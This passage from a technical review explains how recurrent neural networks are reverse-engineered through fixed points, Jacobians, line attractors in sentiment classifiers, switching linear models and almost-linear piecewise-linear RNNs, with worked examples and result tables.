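The quantity q is half the squared speed of the state, so it is zero only at a fixed point. For a network that moves in steps, the change per step replaces F. An optimiser adjusts the state x until q stops falling. This search can also find saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Running the network forwards would find only attractors, and running it backwards would find only points that repel in every direction. Because the search can get stuck, Sussillo and Barak repeat it from hundreds of states that the network visits during its task. They hold the input constant, at zero if the task uses brief pulses.

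Some searches end where q is small but not zero. For example, dx/dt = x² + r has no fixed point when r is positive, but the state slows down near x = 0. With r = 0.0001, the state takes about 314 units of time to pass through this region. In a task that lasts 30 units, a state near 0 hardly moves. Sussillo and Barak call such a point the ghost of a fixed point, because a real one appears when r falls to zero. They include ghosts and other slow points in their analysis, since few realistic tasks need a memory that lasts forever.

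The analyst has to decide how slowly the state must move at a point for that point to count as fixed. At the ghost, q is 5·10⁻⁹, so it counts as a fixed point under a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ but not under one of 10⁻⁹. Current practice varies widely. *JEDI* (2026), for example, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex.

### Memory and input selection in the Jacobian

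At each of these points the analyst computes the Jacobian J, whose entries give the effect of a small change in one unit on the next value of another. A small deviation d from the point then follows

d(t+1) ≈ J·d(t) + B·u(t)

where B contains the network's sensitivity to each input. An eigenvalue λ of J has a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| steps, so eigenvalues near 1 mark directions in which the network remembers. In continuous time, eigenvalues near 0 do.

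Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the network keeps the information, and the left eigenvector determines how much of each input gets into that memory. The two can be quite different, as in this pair of units:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t)

For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0), so only x₁ holds a lasting value. The left eigenvector is (1, 2), so an input that raises x₂ by 1 eventually raises x₁ by 2, through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. An input that raises x₁ by 2 and lowers x₂ by 1 has no lasting effect, because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. In both cases, the immediate effect on x₁ differs from the lasting one.

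Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three trained networks. The first had 1,000 units and solved the flip-flop task, in which it had to remember three bits set by +1 and −1 pulses on three channels. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles mattered, they varied the size of a pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddle controls the switch, because it comes from an intervention.

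The second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies set by a constant input. The search found a fixed point in the middle of each cycle, with two unstable directions in which the state spirals outwards. The spiral's frequency closely matched the target for all 51 waves, even though the cycles ran far from the fixed points. A purely linear spiral would keep growing, so the linearisation explains the wave's frequency but not why its height stays steady.

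The third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses. It stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and moved the previous pulse into the older slot with a mean squared error of 0.074. The second figure means a typical error of about 0.27 on pulses between −1 and 1, so the linear systems describe this step only approximately.

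### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem leaves out

The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports linearising near hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value of exactly 1 (or, in continuous time, a real part of exactly 0). Near such a point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the paths of the nonlinear system into those of its linearisation. For step-by-step updates, the usual version of the theorem also requires an invertible Jacobian. The theorem guarantees that the linear model has the correct stability, but it doesn't determine how far from the point the model remains useful.

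Three one-unit updates show what can happen when an eigenvalue is exactly 1:

x(t+1) = x(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)³

x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)³

All three updates have the same linearisation at zero, which predicts that any small value stays where it is. A value of 0.1 stays there forever under the first update, falls to 0.022 after 1,000 steps under the second, and passes 1 after about 50 steps under the third. We therefore cannot use the linear model to tell a memory from slow forgetting or an instability.

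Memories often depend on these marginally stable points. On a line attractor, every point has an eigenvalue of 1, because a step along the line leads to another fixed point. The theorem does not apply to slow points either, since they are not fixed points. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge that the theorem does not cover non-hyperbolic points but say this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. That is plausible for behaviour within a trial, but claims about longer times are less safe.

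Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, re-examined two networks that earlier researchers had explained with a line and a ring of slow points. They start from a true fixed point and extend the slow directions of its linearisation into a curved surface that nearby trajectories approach. They then fit the motion on that surface with a polynomial differential equation, which can describe several fixed points at once.

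Marraffa and colleagues found that in a 256-unit network that remembers an angle, the ring of states contains only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. The network's state moves slowly along both arcs from the unstable point to the stable one, so almost every remembered angle eventually drifts to the same value. They argue that this structure is to be expected because it survives tiny changes in the weights that would destroy a true ring of fixed points.

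The other network, with 100 units, classifies the evidence in one of two input streams as positive or negative. Without evidence, the supposed line attractor is a slow path to a single stable point. With evidence, the network has two stable points, and the evidence moves the boundary between them. A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable reproduced the trajectories with a mean error of about 0.03. For both networks, the older account describes behaviour well during a trial but wrongly predicts what happens over a long wait.

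Noise can also shift a network's effective fixed points, as *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports, so a search that uses the noise-free equations may find slightly wrong positions.

### A line attractor for movie and restaurant reviews

The best-known application to a practical task is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained networks to decide whether a text is positive or negative, using 50,000 IMDB movie reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared an ordinary ("vanilla") recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU and an update gate network, which has a single gate, with a bag-of-words model that only adds up a weight for each word:

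| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Plots of its individual units look erratic, but two or three directions contain about 90% of the variation in its hidden state. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" move the state in opposite directions along a curve. This suggested that the network has a line attractor, and that the state's position along it represents the sentiment of the review so far.

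Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout. When they started the network in random states without input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a direction with a time constant of 1,000 words retains 84% of its initial value, and one with a time constant of 100 retains 17%. Few directions can therefore carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

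The left eigenvector of the slowest direction separated positive words from negative ones, and neutral words had almost no effect along it. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve. So the network mainly counts positive and negative words, adding each word's sentiment to a total.

The linearised model reproduces a single step of the LSTM with an error of about 10%, but over many steps it drifts away from the network and classifies reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the loss of accuracy comes from the approximation rather than from linearity itself. The line attractor probably makes the drift worse, because errors along the line persist and add up. If each word added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error after a 175-word review would be 1.75.

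Nearly every combination of network and dataset used the same mechanism. One exception was the vanilla network on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. Because Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the best-performing networks for each combination, the results do not show how often training produces a different mechanism. The line attractor is specific to two-class tasks. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found that networks sorting texts into N unordered categories use an attractor with N − 1 dimensions, while those predicting ordered ratings use one with two dimensions, sentiment and intensity.

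### How the networks handle "not bad"

On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words lowered the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, by about four points. The line attractor could not explain this loss because it tracks a count of positive and negative words, which ignores their order.

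They first trained a network on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the next word's value and "not" reverses the next four. Both words pushed the state off the line attractor, into a region where the same input has a different effect, and it stayed off the line for as long as the modification was supposed to last.

For real reviews, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the network's response to the following word. The strongest modifiers included "not", "never" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the states these modifiers produce, and the effects decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Movement along these directions does not appear in the usual plot of the two directions with the most activity.

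Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The network could no longer handle negation and emphasis but still added up positive and negative words. Removing random directions had a negligible effect. The modifier directions also explain why the GRU gives extra weight to the first words of a review. Its trained starting state already lies in the region that the word "extremely" moves the state into. Removing this initial emphasis changed the accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews.

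Finally, they added these effects to the bag-of-words model, as modifier words whose influence fades exponentially. On Yelp, this raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, the extended model reached 90.75%, between the GRU (89.63%) and the LSTM (91.59%). Few analyses of recurrent networks find a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and turn it into a much simpler model that works nearly as well, as this one did. It still relied on linearisation, but the most informative Jacobians came from states the network was passing through rather than from fixed points.

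### From separate linearisations to a switching model

A collection of fixed points can be run as a model only with a rule for choosing which linearisation to use at each step. The usual rule is to pick the nearest fixed point. For the one-unit memory, a state of 0.45 is closest to the fixed point at 0, whose linearisation predicts a next state of 0.90. A state of 0.50 is closest to the fixed point at 0.96, whose linearisation predicts 0.88. The true next states are 0.72 and 0.76, so both predictions are too high, and the prediction wrongly decreases as the state increases from 0.45 to 0.50.

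A switching linear dynamical system, an older kind of statistical model, makes the choice part of the model:

h(t) = A_z·h(t−1) + V_z·u(t) + b_z + noise

The label z takes one of K values, each with its own matrices. In the basic version, z changes at random with fixed probabilities, while in the recurrent version those probabilities depend on the hidden state. Each of the K regimes is easy to analyse, but the user has to choose K. Adding regimes fits the data better but makes the model harder to understand, and a line attractor with a different linearisation at each point would need very many regimes.

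Smith and colleagues get around this by taking all the matrices from a single recurrent network F and training both models together. Their Jacobian switching model has its own state a(t):

e(t) = E(a(t−1))

a(t) − e(t) = J(e(t))·(a(t−1) − e(t)) + B(e(t))·(u(t) − u*)

The expansion network E is a small neural network that takes the current state and outputs a point e(t) to linearise around. J and B are the Jacobians of F at that point with respect to the state and the input, respectively, and u* is a reference input, usually zero. Since e(t) can take any value, the model can switch among infinitely many linear systems without extra weights.

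The training loss has four terms. Two are the task errors of the recurrent network and the switching model. The third penalises the distance between e(t) and F(e(t), u*), which makes the proposed points nearly fixed. The fourth penalises the distance between the states of the two models. In the experiments, the fixed-point term had a weight of 100, the state term 10 or 20, and the task terms 1 or 3. After training, each model can run without the other.

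The first experiment again used the 3-bit memory task, with a 100-unit GRU and 25-step trials. The switching model had much less error simulating the GRU over whole trials than the standard method had predicting it one step at a time. At each memory state, the left eigenvectors responded only to inputs that would flip a bit.

In the second experiment, a vanilla network of 128 units received two noisy streams and had to add up only the one that a context signal selected. The switching model learned two line attractors, one for each context. Each had a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, and the corresponding left eigenvector was sensitive to the relevant stream and nearly insensitive to the other.

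For the third, Smith and colleagues put the pair of models inside LFADS, an existing method for inferring hidden dynamics from spikes. They used 2,296 trials recorded from 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through mazes. The switching model used practically the same linear system at every step of every trial. Its four main rotation frequencies closely matched those from jPCA, a separate method that looks for rotations in neural data.

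### When joint training changes the network

In the 3-bit task, joint training changed the mechanism. An ordinary GRU had stable fixed points at the eight memory states and saddles between them, much like Sussillo and Barak's network. The jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points in place of these stable points and saddles, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Smith and colleagues found the same change when they started joint training from different random weights and from the weights of a trained ordinary GRU.

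The switching model therefore explains the jointly trained GRU but would misdescribe the ordinary one, although both store three bits. Their responses to a small push would distinguish them, as with the two memories in the background section. In the jointly trained GRU, a push along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.975 keeps 53% of its size after the 25 steps of a trial.

For the other two tasks, ordinary training gave much the same result. The vanilla network also had two line attractors, though some of its other eigenvalues had larger imaginary parts, and ordinary LFADS also learned a single linear system. These comparisons justify using the switching model as an explanation for these tasks. Without them, the single linear system in the monkey data could have been a product of the training penalty, which favours dynamics that are easy to linearise.

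To explain a network already in use, one could freeze its weights and train only the expansion network. The linear model might then fit less well, but the size of the error would measure how far the network departs from switching between linear systems. Joint training makes more sense for someone who can choose a new network and wants one that is easy to analyse. Smith and colleagues suggest that joint training might also make networks more robust, but say that larger studies would have to establish this.

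The linear systems are readable, but the rule for choosing among them is still opaque because it is a two-layer neural network, with at least 20,000 weights for the GRU.

### The same behaviour from different dynamics

Many researchers have treated a network's fixed points as characteristic of the task it was trained on. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) restates the view that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but share the same arrangement of fixed points. If that held in general, the analysis of one network would apply to every network trained on that task, and perhaps to the brain.

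Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, confirm the regularity for ordinary training but show that the tasks do not require it. For each of three tasks, they trained 40 ordinary networks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and found the familiar attractors. They then trained more networks, penalising each one when its activity could linearly predict an earlier network's activity. The penalty excluded activity that directly drives the output, since this must be similar in networks that solve the same task.

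The new networks used oscillations. In the 3-bit task, one of them had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memory states. In a task that required remembering an angle, there was no longer a ring of fixed points, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay. In a network that added up one of two streams depending on context, the trajectories had a different shape in each context, whereas ordinary networks use separate regions of state space.

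A search for fixed points in these networks finds unstable points at the centre of the oscillations, as it did in the sine-wave network, but the memory is in the moving state. An analyst who expected every memory to rest at a fixed point would misread them. These networks usually performed somewhat worse than ordinary ones under training conditions, although one did clearly better at remembering angles when both the noise and the delay were large. Qian and Pehlevan had to force these solutions, so their results show that such solutions are possible but not how common they are.

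Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes four in networks trained on a single memory task: separate fixed points, slow paths towards one fixed point, a limit cycle, and a mixture of a fixed point and a cycle. Noise causes errors in different ways, for example by pushing the state into the region of the wrong fixed point or off the correct slow path. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), the state slows down during the delay and looks like a stable memory but eventually joins a cycle.

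In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) used more than 35,000 networks to study what determines whether a network uses slow points or a cycle. In the simplest version of their task, a network has to stay silent for a fixed delay and then respond. Its state can move slowly past a line of slow points, or it can follow a cycle that reaches the response region at the right time. Longer delays and higher learning rates made cycles more likely. One network changed from slow points to a cycle during training.

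Their theory offers a reason. Training fails above a certain learning rate, and this limit falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points but only with the second to third power for cycles. Doubling the delay therefore divides the limit by 16 to 32 for slow points and by 4 to 8 for cycles. A small change to the task, requiring the network to stay silent for 30 milliseconds after responding, also led most of the networks to learn cycles. An experimenter might add such a pause without much thought, and Kurtkaya and colleagues warn neuroscientists against treating the mechanism found in one version of a task as fundamental.

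Slow points and a cycle produce nearly the same activity during a trial, so even a perfect fit to that activity would not distinguish them. They can be distinguished by letting the network run past the end of the trial, since the state settles down with slow points, while a network on a cycle keeps repeating its response. This check is very easy in an artificial network but much harder in an animal, whose neural connections may change between the beginning and the end of a trial.

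## Networks built from linear pieces

In a piecewise-linear RNN (PLRNN), one linear rule holds exactly throughout each region of the state space, so an analyst can find fixed points by solving one linear equation per region instead of searching for states that barely change. But a PLRNN with 30 units can have more than a billion regions, too many for a person to inspect each one's rule.

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reduce that number by making most of the units linear. Their network has M units, but only P of them pass through a rectifier:

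z(t+1) = A·z(t) + W·Φ(z(t)) + h

The function Φ leaves the first M − P values unchanged and replaces negative values among the last P with zero. The region depends only on the signs of those P units, so there are at most 2^P regions, however large M is. A network with 20 units, two of them nonlinear, has a 20-dimensional state but no more than four linear rules. If we write 1 for each nonlinear unit that is positive and 0 for each that is not, every region gets a label such as 01, and a trajectory becomes a sequence of labels.

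### Real and virtual fixed points

A single nonlinear unit is enough to show how the analysis works:

z(t+1) = 0.5·z(t) − max(0, z(t)) + 1

The rule is 0.5·z + 1 for negative z and −0.5·z + 1 for positive z. Setting each rule equal to z gives the candidate fixed points 2 and 0.667, respectively. Since 0.667 is positive, the rule that produced it applies there, and it is a real fixed point. The candidate 2 is also positive, but it came from the rule for negative z. The rule for positive z sends it to 0, so 2 is only a virtual fixed point.

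A virtual fixed point still affects the motion. A state that starts at −3 moves toward the virtual fixed point at 2, through −0.5 to 0.75, where a different rule applies. It then approaches 0.667 from alternating sides, through 0.625 and 0.688, because the factor there is −0.5. These five states have the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

With P nonlinear units there are up to 2^P such equations, and most of their solutions are virtual. The SCYFI algorithm avoids solving them all by starting with the equation for one region and, if the solution is virtual, moving to the region where that solution lies. In the example, a search that starts with the negative region finds 2, which lies in the positive region, so it solves that region's equation next and finds 0.667. Brändle and colleagues report that this avoids the exponential growth in work under some conditions, but the search can miss fixed points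 if it starts in the wrong places.

### What the labels record

Brenner and colleagues prove that the sequence of labels preserves important topological properties of the dynamics. Trained on data alone, their networks recovered the known minimal piecewise-linear descriptions of the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems.

How much an analyst can learn about the state from the labels depends on the dynamics. In the chaotic tent map, every step doubles the distance between neighbouring states, so ten successive labels narrow the starting state to an interval about 0.002 wide. In the two-unit network that adds marked numbers, the label is the same whether the stored total is 2.7 or 3.4. Labels don't distinguish the values of a graded memory within one region, so the analyst has to look at that region's eigenvalues instead.

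Noise makes the labels uncertain near a boundary. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) replace each hard switch with a probability that depends on the unit's distance from zero. If the switching noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a unit at 0.05 counts as positive with a probability of 69%, so the data could still plausibly have come from the neighbouring region.

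They then took 12 almost-linear networks trained on the Lorenz system and adjusted them to make short windows of data more probable under this noisy model. The fit to held-out data improved, but the dynamics got worse. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, fell far below its true value, so the models had become too stable. Adjusting only the noise levels also improved the fit but left the dynamics unchanged. An analyst who picked the model with the best fit would have drawn the wrong conclusions about the dynamics, even if its labels were clear.

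### Continuous time without a numerical solver

Brändle and colleagues use the right-hand side of the almost-linear network as a rate of change:

dz/dt = A·z + W·Φ(z) + h

The same weights produce different dynamics in continuous time. With the numbers from the one-unit example, the rate of change is 0.5·z + 1 for negative z and −0.5·z + 1 for positive z. This gives two real fixed points, an unstable one at −2 and a stable one at 2. To reproduce a discrete network's behaviour in continuous time, we would need new weights, which we can compute with the matrix logarithm where it exists.

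Within region k, where the matrix is W_k, the solution has a closed form as long as W_k is invertible:

z(t) = exp(W_k·t)·(z(0) + W_k⁻¹·h) − W_k⁻¹·h

If the state in the example starts at −1, it follows z(t) = exp(0.5·t) − 2 until it reaches zero at t = 1.39. After that it follows z(t) = 2 − 2·exp(−0.5·(t − 1.39)). These two formulas give the state at every moment without a numerical solver, so training cannot produce weights that rely on solver errors.

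With several units, each unit's value is a constant plus a sum of exponentials, and there is generally no formula for when such a sum reaches zero. Brändle and colleagues therefore search for the crossing time. Comparing a unit's sign at two observations is not enough, because the unit may cross zero twice between them. Their algorithm instead computes bounds on each nonlinear unit's value over a whole interval of time. If the bounds exclude zero for every unit, no crossing occurs in that interval. Otherwise, the algorithm uses bounds on the slope to narrow the interval or, if that fails, splits it and examines the earlier part first. The earliest crossing among all the units determines the next region. The algorithm then moves 0.0001 units of time past that crossing so that rounding errors do not make it find the same one again.

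Training also requires knowing how each weight shifts a crossing. If f(t, φ) is the value of the unit that crosses zero and φ is a weight, then

dt/dφ = −(∂f/∂φ)/(∂f/∂t)

In the example, the formula gives a derivative of −2 for the crossing time with respect to the bias, so raising the bias from 1 to 1.01 makes the crossing happen about 0.02 earlier. The formula fails when a trajectory touches a boundary without crossing it, because ∂f/∂t is then zero, and the algorithm discards the gradient. Such contacts are rare, but they can cause a grazing bifurcation that changes the network's behaviour.

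Cycles can be calculated too. Suppose a cycle passes through r regions and starts on a boundary, where one of the M coordinates is zero. The unknowns are the other M − 1 coordinates and the r times spent in the regions. Reaching the correct boundary each time gives r equations, and returning to the starting point gives M − 1 more. The method can find unstable cycles, which a simulation would never settle on, but it needs a first guess of the sequence of regions and the crossing times. For networks with fewer than 40 units, fewer than 30 of them nonlinear, a calculation took less than 15 seconds.

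Brändle and colleagues tried this on a simulated neuron whose voltage rises to a threshold and then resets. They used a network with 25 units, two of them nonlinear. Its state moved from one linear region to another at about the times of the spikes, so the boundaries between regions correspond to a recognisable event. They then fitted a model with six nonlinear units to a voltage recording from a real cortical neuron, and found a cycle that matches the spiking and a stable fixed point beside it. The model therefore predicts that the cell can either fire repeatedly or rest under the same conditions. Such bistability is common in cortical neurons, but confirming it in this cell would take an experiment that pushes it from one state to the other.

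### Speed, accuracy and irregular data

The geometry error in the comparison below measures how differently the true and simulated trajectories fill the state space, with 0 for a perfect match. Errors are medians with median absolute deviations, and training times are means with standard deviations for ten nonlinear units. The two neural ODEs differ in their solvers, one using adaptive step sizes and the other a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method.

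| Model | Lorenz system | Training time | Simulated spikes, regular data | Simulated spikes, irregular data | Recorded neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PLRNN | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 33 ± 5 s | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.6 |
| Discrete PLRNN | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 4.7 ± 0.2 s | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.5 |
| Neural ODE, adaptive steps | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 107 ± 5 s | 6 ± 3 | 7.5 ± 0.9 | 6.5 ± 2.0 |
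| Neural ODE, Runge–Kutta | 0.57 ± 0.29 | 154 ± 14 s | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 6.2 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 1.5 |

On the Lorenz system, the difference between the continuous PLRNN and the best neural ODE is well within the spread. The discrete PLRNN has a small but statistically significant advantage over the continuous one and trains about seven times faster. SINDy did best, with 0.17, because its library contained exactly the terms of the Lorenz equations, but it failed on the spiking neuron.

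The argument for continuous time is that it can handle irregularly spaced data. To test this, Brändle and colleagues kept a random 10% of the observations and filled the gaps by linear interpolation for the discrete network, which needs evenly spaced data. With 20% of the observations, the discrete network's error fell to 6.3 ± 0.8, against 6.0 ± 2.0 for the continuous one, and the continuous network's advantage practically disappeared. The Runge–Kutta neural ODE also handled the sparser data, so the benefit there comes from continuous time and not from the linear pieces. The linear pieces make training faster than for a neural ODE and allow fixed points and cycles to be calculated directly.

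The results were similar for irregularly timed heart-rate measurements. For the person with the most measurements, the forecasting error was 1.51 for the continuous PLRNN, 1.57 for the Runge–Kutta neural ODE and 2.96 for the discrete PLRNN.

Brändle and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Training occasionally stops because of numerical instability, apparently when a region's matrix has eigenvectors that are hard to compute accurately. The search for crossings restarts after every change of region, so networks with many boundaries are slower to run. The methods for finding fixed points and cycles can miss some. They tested only networks with a single recurrent layer, and note that deeper ones would be harder to analyse.

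### How much nonlinearity a task needs

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) vary P, the number of nonlinear units, to find out how many a task requires. Their readout is linear, so any nonlinear computation must happen in the recurrent part.

In classifying movie reviews, networks with no nonlinear units did about as well as networks with 100. One direction with an eigenvalue near 1 accounted for 98% of the variation in the state, much like the line attractor that earlier researchers had found in LSTMs. The words entered the network as pretrained vectors that already separated "good" from "bad", so the recurrent part only had to add them up. The result therefore doesn't show that judging sentiment is a linear problem.

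Other tasks needed one nonlinear unit. In the copying task, the network sees eight symbols of four kinds, waits 200 steps and then must repeat them. Linear networks beat chance but never reached high accuracy, while networks with a single nonlinear unit often recalled everything. In one such network, the state stayed in one of the two regions during the delay and moved to the other for the recall. It travelled along a path that leads into a cycle. The symbols determined where it entered the path, so its position at the end of the delay identified them. Adding more nonlinear units made performance worse. Fully nonlinear networks trained erratically and spread their activity over hundreds of regions.

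Brenner and Koppe also prove that a linear network of this type cannot add two marked numbers from a stream while ignoring the rest. One nonlinear unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. In that network, the output drifts at a constant rate, and each marked number moves it to a parallel path that arrives at the correct sum after 100 steps. The sum is correct only at that moment, whereas the two-unit network with a line attractor holds its total indefinitely. Replacing the rectifier with a hyperbolic tangent made the error about ten times larger, because the network could no longer separate the two linear processes cleanly.

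They then trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks at once. Some tasks required a response towards a stimulus and others a response away from it. Each mapping is linear, but a linear network cannot switch between them. Linear networks solved only two of the tasks, and adding one nonlinear unit improved performance on nearly all the others. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units were clearly more accurate than fully nonlinear ones. With 500, the fully nonlinear networks were the most accurate, although those with one to eight nonlinear units remained competitive.

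The much harder SCAN benchmark requires a model to translate commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into a sequence of actions. Brenner and Koppe used one network to read the command and another to produce the actions, each with 128 units. Linear networks got 20–30% of the sequences right. Accuracy exceeded 99.9% when 32 of the units in each network were nonlinear, and was about 96% when all of them were.

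Thirty-two nonlinear units allow 4.3 billion regions per network. A more readable version had only four nonlinear units in the second network and still exceeded 99%. The second network's regions separated commands containing "and" from those containing "after". However, the first network was fully nonlinear, with up to 2^128 regions, so much of the complexity had moved there, where these labels do not apply.

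### Merging redundant regions

A network with few nonlinear units may fail to learn a system that it can represent. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) therefore train a network with ten nonlinear units and then remove the unnecessary ones.

Unless I − W_k is singular, a region's fixed-point equation has exactly one solution, so the region contains at most one fixed point. A system with five fixed points therefore needs at least five regions, provided trajectories visit all the regions concerned. It also needs at least three nonlinear units, because two units allow only four regions.

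Making a nonlinear unit linear removes its boundary and merges the regions on either side. If the last of three units becomes linear, for example, the regions 010 and 011 merge into 01. Tamura and Tanaka's algorithm lists every combination of units that it can make linear without merging two regions that each contain a fixed point. They then retrain the chosen network while gradually replacing max(0, x) with

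(1 − a)·max(0, x) + a·x

where a rises from 0 to 1. The original network serves as the teacher.

They tested the method on chaotic systems with several fixed points, using 30 random starts for each. Success meant reaching a minimal description that also reproduced the dynamics:

| System | Fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduction and retraining | Fixed points in the right place after retraining |
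|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

On the flip-flop task, success rose from 48% to 92% for two bits and from 29% to 78% for three. All the minimal networks had the correct memory states, but the retrained three-bit networks had only 41% of the expected saddles between those states. Because saddles control how a network switches from one memory to another, two minimal networks can store the same bits and still respond differently to a weak pulse.

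The Dadras results show that a description with few regions can still be wrong. The minimal description had five regions with fixed points and a sixth that had none but was still needed to guide the flow. Most of its fixed points were in the wrong place, and the original ten-unit networks had already misplaced some of them.

The reduced networks were usually less accurate than the originals, and retraining sometimes rearranged the transitions between regions. A reduced network is therefore a new, simpler model of the system and cannot be assumed to summarize the original network. The merging rule preserves only fixed points. If a network stores its memory in a cycle, as in the copying task, the rule may merge regions that the cycle needs, and only retraining and testing would show whether it had. Listing the permitted combinations took 0.2 seconds for ten nonlinear units but 10.2 seconds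 for 14, so an exhaustive search will not work for hundreds.

### When the regions become too many to read

Making a model easier to read can make it less accurate, even for the three-variable Lorenz system. The system has three fixed points, which two nonlinear units can represent because they give up to four linear regions. But Brändle and colleagues found that the discrete PLRNN's geometry error fell from 3.84 with two nonlinear units to 1.18 with five and 0.24 with ten, which give up to 1,024 regions. They argue that having many regions is not a practical concern because earlier work needed only a few. Their own results suggest that an accurate attractor takes more, though a few may be enough for the coarse structure.

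How easily an analyst can interpret a network depends more on how many regions its trajectories visit than on how many exist. In the copying task, networks with ten nonlinear units used only a small part of their 1,024 regions. If a trajectory visits only a few regions, an analyst can examine each one and draw the transitions between them. If it visits hundreds, only statistics about the region labels are practical, and these can become uninformative too. When Brenner and Koppe compared the labels across the 11 cognitive tasks, networks with two or four nonlinear units used the same regions for related tasks, but networks with 64 used different regions for each task, so the labels no longer showed which tasks were related.

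Other designs shrink the state instead. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* argues that high-dimensional hidden states hamper analysis. *Contrastive and Multi-Task Learning on Noisy Brain Signals with Nonlinear Dynamical Signatures* (2026) describes each unit of a dendritic PLRNN as applying a weighted sum of shifted rectifiers, so fewer units can produce complicated behaviour. The result may be easier to draw, but it does not have fewer linear pieces. For example, three units with ten thresholds each divide a three-dimensional space into 11³ = 1,331 regions.

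The shallow PLRNN applies H rectifiers to mixtures of its M units. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of linear regions, equal to the number of ways to choose at most M of the H rectifiers. With three units and 50 rectifiers, the limit is 20,876 regions.

Many pieces can still be readable if they all follow one rule. DynaMix, a model with about 10,000 parameters, combines several almost-linear RNNs and continues a short sample from a system it has never seen, without further training. Its developers trained it on about 600,000 trajectories from 34 systems. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it step by step and found that even the rectifiers in its component networks were unnecessary. They ended with DynaBase, which has two parameters,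 or one in its simplest form:

z(t+1) = c′ + α·(z(t) − c)

Here c is the point in the sample closest to the current state, and c′ is the point that followed it. If c is 1, c′ is 1.2 and the state is 1.1, the next state is 1.2 plus α times 0.1. With α = 0, the model copies the sample and eventually repeats part of it. With α between 0 and 1, the state never moves further from the sample. With α above 1, deviations grow until another sample point becomes the closest, which can produce chaos. A sample of 2,000 points gives up to 2,000 linear pieces, all with the same factor α.

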